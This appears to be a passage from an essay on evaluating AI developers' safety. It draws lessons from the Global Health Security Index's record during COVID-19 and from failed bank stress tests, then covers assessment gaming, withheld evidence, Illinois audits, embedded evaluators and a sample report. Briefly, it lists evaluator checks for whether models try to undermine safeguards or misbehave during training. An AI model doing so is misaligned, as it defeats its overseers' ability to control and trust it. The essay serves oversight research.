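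Some data from before COVID-19 supported the index. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that each additional ten points on the index was associated with a 4.8% lower proportion of deaths from communicable diseases.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with high scores seemed to do worse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with reported deaths per million people up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. A study of wealthy countries, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached the conclusion stated in its title. Most published tests of the index reached a similar conclusion, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

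Part of the problem was that researchers had looked too soon. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was -0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

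Another problem is that countries with good health systems count more of their dead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided reported COVID-19 deaths by estimates of the true number. High-income countries reported 74.6% of their estimated deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa 8.8%. With the same true death rate, high-income countries would have reported more than eight times as many deaths per person as sub-Saharan Africa. Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people.

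After correcting for both, Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10% higher score was associated with a 15.7% lower death rate in the first 100 days after a country's first case. At 300 days the difference was 10.3%, but the uncertainty range extends to no effect.

### Did the corrections rescue the index?

The same group's main test, in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), used a different measure. They estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, in 183 countries for 2020 and 2021. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. Before this adjustment, countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more excess deaths (a correlation of 0.11). After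 it, they tended to have fewer (a correlation of -0.39).

After adjustment for national income, a score five points higher on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower, so a 20-point difference between two countries would correspond to a difference of about 0.84 in the ratio. The global average ratio was 1.79, so this is a large effect if it is real.

One reason for caution is that the result depends on which model of excess deaths one trusts for the countries with the worst records. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that models deaths where records are poor. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist instead, the relationship disappeared. They argue that those models rely more on reported deaths and so repeat the original bias, and they may be right.

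The statistics are also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Because the researchers tested 57 measures, they set a strict p-value threshold of 0.0009. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. After the adjustment for income, the p-value for the overall score was 0.0015, which is too high to meet the threshold. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website, so they had an interest in the result. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, although the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

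Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, found no meaningful relationship between countries' scores in the 2019 edition of the index and either how many people caught the virus or how many of those infected died. Their study covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and also relied on IHME's estimates, which correct for under-reporting. They adjusted for differences such as income and, for deaths, also for age, body weight and smoking.

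Trust predicted infections better than readiness scores did. Countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that, if this relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust might have reduced infections worldwide by 40%. Trust in government had a smaller but still significant association with fewer infections.

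The two teams measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed, and a well-organised health system might prevent some of those deaths without stopping the virus. Still, if a readiness score is useful only for one outcome and one set of estimates, a government should be careful about relying on it.

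*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the dispute over modelled deaths by using only 59 countries with complete monthly records. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies scored about ten points higher than emerging ones on average and also had fewer excess deaths. Within each group, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. This suggests that much of the index's apparent success came from distinguishing rich countries from poorer ones, which does not require 140 questions. It does not prove that the index is useless, because splitting a small sample makes any relationship harder to detect.

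PHCC reaches a more favourable conclusion in a briefing on its own later research, finding that the index is a valid predictor for places that are not islands, though not of how their economies fared. Islands could close their borders more easily than other countries, so geography may have helped some of them more than any plan did.

The parts of the index did not predict equally well. The table gives some of the age-adjusted correlations from the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, where a more negative number means that a higher score went with fewer excess deaths:

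| Part of the index | Correlation with excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | -0.60 |
| Overall score | -0.39 |
| Emergency planning | -0.27 |
| Exercises to practise the plans | -0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | -0.03 |

General competence predicted survival much better than plans and drills did. The broader category that includes government effectiveness was also the only part of the index still related to deaths when the researchers used the other two sets of estimates. The United States had the highest overall score, but 40 of 57 high-income countries had a lower ratio of excess deaths than it did. Ledesma and colleagues blame a fragmented response, in which states followed different strategies, early rules delayed diagnostic tests, and officials sent mixed messages.

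### Two stress tests that gave false comfort

Banking supervisors test a bank's readiness by imagining a crisis, estimating how much the bank would lose, and checking whether it would still have enough capital. This kind of stress test is closer to a preparedness assessment than a scorecard is, because the supervisors have to specify what might go wrong.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that back much of the American mortgage market, had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe defaults and interest-rate changes. In July 2008 their regulator still described both as adequately capitalised. In September the government took control of them. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) identifies two faults in how the test modelled ordinary 30-year mortgages. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was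 in force, and the fall in house prices in the test's scenario was too mild. Each fault made the predicted losses much too small.

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published stress tests that required banks to have a core capital ratio of at least 5% after a hypothetical recession. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, scored 10.4%. By October it could no longer fund itself, and the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it and break it up. The test had measured whether Dexia had enough capital to absorb losses, but Dexia relied on short-term borrowing, and its lenders withdrew their funding.

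These two failures show that an institution can comfortably pass a stress test based on too small a crisis or the wrong kind. They can't show how often stress tests mislead, because they are notorious cases and not a representative sample.

### Which lessons apply to AI companies

Counts of AI incidents are probably as biased by under-detection as counts of deaths. Suppose that two AI companies each have 100 serious incidents. If they detect them at the same rates at which rich countries and sub-Saharan Africa recorded COVID-19 deaths, one will report 75 and the other 9. A scorecard that penalised reported incidents would give the second company a better score because it detected fewer of them. Reviewers should therefore ask how much of its activity a company monitors before they compare its record with another company's.

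A developer with more capable agents and more users has more opportunities for something to go wrong, just as a country with more old people does. A fair comparison of incidents would adjust for the number and difficulty of the tasks each developer's agents perform. This would not excuse the incidents, but it would help distinguish poor safety work from greater exposure.

The weak results for emergency plans are a reason not to rely on SaferAI's percentages or the Safety Frameworks grade alone. Like the GHS Index, both draw heavily on public documents. By analogy with government effectiveness, a company's general competence might predict its performance better, including whether managers listen to bad news and whether departments cooperate under pressure. The institute's Governance and Accountability domain covers a small part of this by assessing whistleblowing, and the institute found that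 several companies' whistleblowing records were worse than their policies. But the analogy is loose, because government effectiveness partly reflects wealth and stable institutions, and all the leading AI companies are rich.

Failing to update a risk model is even more dangerous in AI than in mortgages. The institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time, which is useful. But because capabilities grow so quickly, practices that deserved a C last summer may deserve a D now, so a company's grade should be able to fall even when its practices have not changed.

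Dexia's experience matters most for the items that scorecards omit because nobody publishes evidence on them. A company could do well in all six of the institute's domains and still have model weights that a criminal could steal. Scorecards may have to leave out weight security, but a good average score is not evidence about it.

Other features of the pandemic evidence do not apply to AI companies. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months, which gave researchers about 180 comparable outcomes. AI companies will face different failures at different times, and a catastrophe at one company could harm people everywhere, however well its rivals had prepared. A developer can also stop training a dangerous model, so its willingness to stop is part of its readiness. The GHS Index has no real equivalent, because no country could postpone the virus.

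Companies also have more opportunity to game their scores than countries did. Countries had almost no time to react to the GHS Index before COVID-19, whereas the institute's index is in its fourth edition and SaferAI publishes specific suggestions for raising each score. Some of the resulting improvements will be real, but others will only be better wording in company documents, so the scores could become less predictive as they rise.

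Scorecard makers could begin to test their scorecards without waiting for a catastrophe by publishing predictions with each grade, such as which companies will meet their own safety deadlines or how quickly each will contain an intrusion staged by outside testers. Staged intrusions would partly avoid the reporting bias, because the testers would know how many intrusions had taken place. Nine companies is a small sample, but if each edition made several predictions for each company, readers would have some idea after a few years of whether a company with a B- behaves better than one with a D.

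## Choosing the question and reporting the answer

A staged intrusion shows how well a company copes now, while a prediction about its deadlines concerns how well it will cope later. Which one someone needs depends on the decision they have to make.

### Which question a decision needs

Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly needs a current-risk assessment, because people will use the model with the safeguards it has at release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before that decision.

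After an incident, staff have to find out what is still running, what it can reach and whether the same thing could soon happen again. Even these facts take time to collect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but needed six days over three visits. The investigators noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on the last visit. A company should therefore contain its agents before it knows exactly what they did.

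Legislators need to know about preparedness, because a law often takes effect long after they have studied the problem. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the earliest start date for the audits. In those 18 months, capability will grow almost sixfold if it doubles every seven months, and more than 22-fold if it doubles every four. A law written around the models of July 2026 could be out of date before the first audit.

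Decisions about investing in safeguards also have to account for future risk. If a guarded data centre takes two years to build, a finance committee that waits for a finding of high risk before funding it will get the data centre two years too late. A current-risk assessment is enough to justify cheap repairs, such as fixing a faulty filter.

Decisions about the pace of development should depend mainly on whether safeguards are keeping up. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, and the dangerous capability it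 is meant to guard against was 18 months away at the old rate. At twice the rate, the capability is nine months away, so a developer that had six months to spare will now be three months late, and an assessment of its present models would not reveal this.

A company's board usually needs both assessments, because it approves launches as well as budgets. A board that saw only the current-risk findings might approve a harmless product without learning that the next one would lack protection. A regulator can restrict a product now and attach conditions to later ones, and it needs different evidence for each. An insurer writing a one-year policy has to price today's risk and any risk the developer adds before the policy expires.

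### How developers can game the answers

A developer that wants a good result on current risk can offer the assessor its best-behaved model. Companies also have unfinished research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the public product may reach a finding that is correct for that product, but readers may then apply it to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this error "portfolio blindness".

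The tested version may also differ from the one in use. A looser filter or a new tool can change how dangerous a system is even if the model stays the same. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which gives it time to act on what they find, but the final version may behave differently. Assessors should therefore ask for a complete list of models and uses, choose which ones to test, and check that the tested version matches the one people use.

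Timing is another way to weaken an assessment. An assessment completed a week before a much more capable model goes into internal use may be accurate but almost useless. Testers with little time will also find fewer problems. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR was concerned that its rushed evaluation of o3 might be less comprehensive than its earlier evaluation of o1. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

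Periodic assessments that cover internal models, like METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), make it harder to hide a model between launches. A developer that knows the assessment date could still tidy up beforehand, and short-notice inspections would help prevent this. Brundage and colleagues include such inspections only at their highest assurance level.

Preparedness is easier to fake because a developer can publish a polished plan, leave the difficult work until the end, and revise the dates as they approach. An assessor should give most credit for sacrifices the developer has already made, such as delaying a launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining release checklists and decision records, and asking staff how the company makes decisions in practice. Records from before the company knew about the assessment are especially useful, since nobody wrote them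 to impress the assessor.

Scoring developers by the share of promises they keep can reward the wrong one. A developer that makes three easy promises and keeps them all scores 100%, while one that keeps eight of 12 hard promises scores 67%, though it may have done far more. The assessor can avoid this by starting from the safeguards the threat requires, whether or not the developer promised them.

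Readers can see that a current-risk report is narrow if it states its scope, but they may not be able to tell a developer's empty promise from a sincere one until the dangerous capability arrives.

### When a developer withholds evidence

Assessors have to decide how to score what a developer does not disclose. Buck Shlegeris points out that if assessors use their best guess, a developer with unusually poor security does better by staying silent. If they penalise silence, the score is no longer a good estimate of the developer's security, and the developer can tell people that the assessors have no idea what is going on.

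AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then considered the scorecard less credible or useful. They were among the most important people to persuade, and they may have known more about Google's security than Stein-Perlman did. A Google DeepMind spokesperson quoted in TIME later made a similar complaint, that ratings such as SaferAI's did not take all of the company's safety efforts into account.

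In theory, an assessor who carefully estimates the scores of silent developers should end up penalizing silence without adding a separate penalty. Suppose ten developers have security scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, disclosure is free, and the assessor gives every silent developer the average, 55. The five above 55 will disclose. The remaining five average 30, so once the assessor lowers the estimate to 30, those at 40 and 50 will disclose too. This continues until only the lowest-scoring developer is silent.

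But disclosing details about good defences can help attackers. If the developers at 90 and 100 stay silent for this reason, the process stops with six silent developers, four poor and two excellent. Their average is about 48, which is a bad estimate for each of them.

How suspicious a refusal is therefore depends on who is asking. Stein-Perlman (2025) collected public information, so Google could not have answered him without also informing attackers. A company can show its defences to a vetted auditor in confidence, so refusing the auditor is more suspicious. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They also want disputes to be arbitrated fairly.

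An assessor can also score disclosure separately, so readers can see that a developer withheld information without having to accept a guess about what it left out. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* does this for information about AI models, and includes Google's statement that it withholds further details of its training data for security reasons.

In a current-risk assessment, the missing facts already exist, and an assessor can find some of them by testing the public model without the developer's help. For the rest, the assessor can report a range, such as "security somewhere between stopping amateurs and stopping organised criminals".

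In a preparedness assessment, some of the missing facts may not exist yet, such as whether the board would delay a profitable model. Budgets and schedules do exist, but usually only the company can see them. The developer has less excuse for hiding these than for hiding details of its present defences, because a schedule for building defences helps a thief less than a map of the network, though it shows how long a gap will last. Publishing a plan is also part of preparing, since staff and regulators can then hold the company to it. A developer that says nothing about its plans therefore deserves a harsher inference than one that says nothing about its present defences.

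In its later wording, AI Lab Watch's security criterion was that companies should prepare to protect their models from the most capable attackers by the time AI massively boosts research. A copy of Stein-Perlman's scorecard from after he stopped maintaining it in September 2025 appears to give Google DeepMind 5%, Anthropic 3% and the other five companies 0%. A company could have the best defences in the industry and still score close to zero on this criterion. This suggests that Google's staff could have been right that its present security was good, even if Stein-Perlman was also right that it was far from ready.

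### Whether a developer kept its word

Some assessments ask a third question, whether a developer did what it promised or what the law required. A developer that keeps weak promises may still pose a high risk, and one that breaks a rule may pose a low risk if the rule protected nobody.

The audits in Illinois will mostly answer this third question. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, governance and internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law also requires those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an outsider every year for "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, auditors may have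 no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be released within 30 days.

The developer writes its own framework, so it can make compliance easier by writing an undemanding one. Skadden notes that the developer can also change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expected to miss a security deadline might therefore move the deadline and pass the audit. MS Law Group, describing the bill before the governor signed it, wrote that auditors must also look for "material gaps". A demanding auditor might take these to include the absence of safeguards that the framework should have contained.

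Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about two days' revenue. The published audits may put more pressure on developers than the fines. The audits could also help an assessor of preparedness, because if a framework specifies when a safeguard is due, the auditor can report whether it was late.

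GovAI's proposed compliance reviews share this limitation. A reviewer can establish that a developer followed its policy, but readers must still decide whether the policy is good enough.

Compliance is hard to judge from outside. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists how fully 16 companies kept voluntary commitments made from July 2023 onwards. The average was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. It seems unlikely that all 11 did nothing, so some may have scored zero because they disclosed nothing.

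Even people with inside information can disagree about whether a developer's commitment has taken effect. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' study of Anthropic and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If Cotra is right, a compliance reviewer should check whether Anthropic has done everything its policy requires once that threshold is crossed. This check would not establish whether Anthropic's models are dangerous now, or whether the company is ready for the faster progress that METR thinks possible.

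### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions. The terms of their access determine which questions they can answer.

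METR has the best access terms so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware, and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. With this access, METR could test Anthropic's current monitoring and ask whether its security programme is behind schedule.

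Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators who work inside a company should have no other significant business with it.

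Redactions are a greater problem for readers interested in preparedness. METR began its study of Anthropic's pace before the new arrangement, but had similarly deep access. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a serious argument, but a reader who disagrees with METR's forecast needs to see the evidence to make a different one. A reader who only wants to know about current risk may be satisfied with METR's conclusion.

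OpenAI announced its first four evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to undermine safeguards.
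- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. None of the evaluators will assess whether OpenAI's security will be ready for its next models.

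Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. These limits would be especially damaging in a preparedness assessment, because an engineer's private opinion of a deadline may be more accurate than the official schedule.

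Evaluators may also soften their reports to keep their access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings about the Hugging Face breach, but told readers they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. According to Reuters, this worry influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

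The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would tell readers how much a finding depends on trusting the company. At the lowest level, an auditor might spend three weeks testing a system and find no evidence that it can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, for $1 million or more, auditors might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. At the third, they might use records of computing power to confirm that the company did no large training runs in secret.

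The first of these findings concerns current risk and the second concerns compliance. The third could help answer any of the three questions, since a secret model could be dangerous now, violate a commitment the developer made, or make the next danger arrive sooner. A higher assurance level makes the facts more reliable without making the future more certain, so a report should state that level separately from the assessor's confidence in the verdict.

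### A one-page report

The report below covers the developer from the hospital example, here called Example Labs. Its best model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert five hours. The assessor sets the danger threshold at 40 hours, three doublings away.

**Example Labs: safety assessment**

| | Current risk | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Adequately handled | Not on track, about six months late |
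| Date | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Scope | Whether any existing model, public or internal, can break into hospital networks without human help | Whether organised criminals could steal a later model that has this ability |
| Not covered | Help for skilled hackers, biological weapons, misaligned models | Theft by states, misuse by customers, misaligned models |
| Confidence | High, about 90% | Moderate, about 70% |
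| Validity period | Six months, or until Example Labs starts using a more capable model or gives an existing one new tools | Nine months, or until Example Labs changes its security plan |
| Main assumptions | Tests brought out the models' full ability. Capability doubles no faster than every four months. | The capability arrives in mid-2028. The eight remaining milestones take 24 months. |
| Evidence withheld | None | Security budget. The assessor relied on the pace of past work instead. |
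| Observation that would reverse the verdict | A model takes over a realistic copy of a hospital network by itself | Outside testers confirm by 1 September 2027 that eight of the 12 milestones are complete |

*Compliance: the assessor did not check whether Example Labs followed its published safety policy.*

The current-risk finding is valid for six months because the assessor uses a cautious doubling time and allows time for reporting and for building filters. The preparedness verdict uses a central estimate of six months per doubling, which puts the capability's arrival in mid-2028. Example Labs would be on course to finish all 12 milestones by then if it finished eight by September 2027, but at its present pace it will have finished only seven.

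Based on the first verdict, the board can keep selling the existing models, as far as this threat is concerned. The second gives the board a reason to speed up the security work or postpone training the model that would need that security.

An accurate summary of the report would be, "On 1 December 2026, Example Labs' models could not break into hospital networks unaided, but the company is about six months behind in protecting a later model that could." If a press officer instead wrote "Independent assessors find Example Labs' AI safe", readers would reasonably conclude that the assessors had considered every danger and expected no trouble next year. Averaging the verdicts into "moderate risk" would also mislead, because readers could not tell whether Example Labs should withdraw a product or improve its security.
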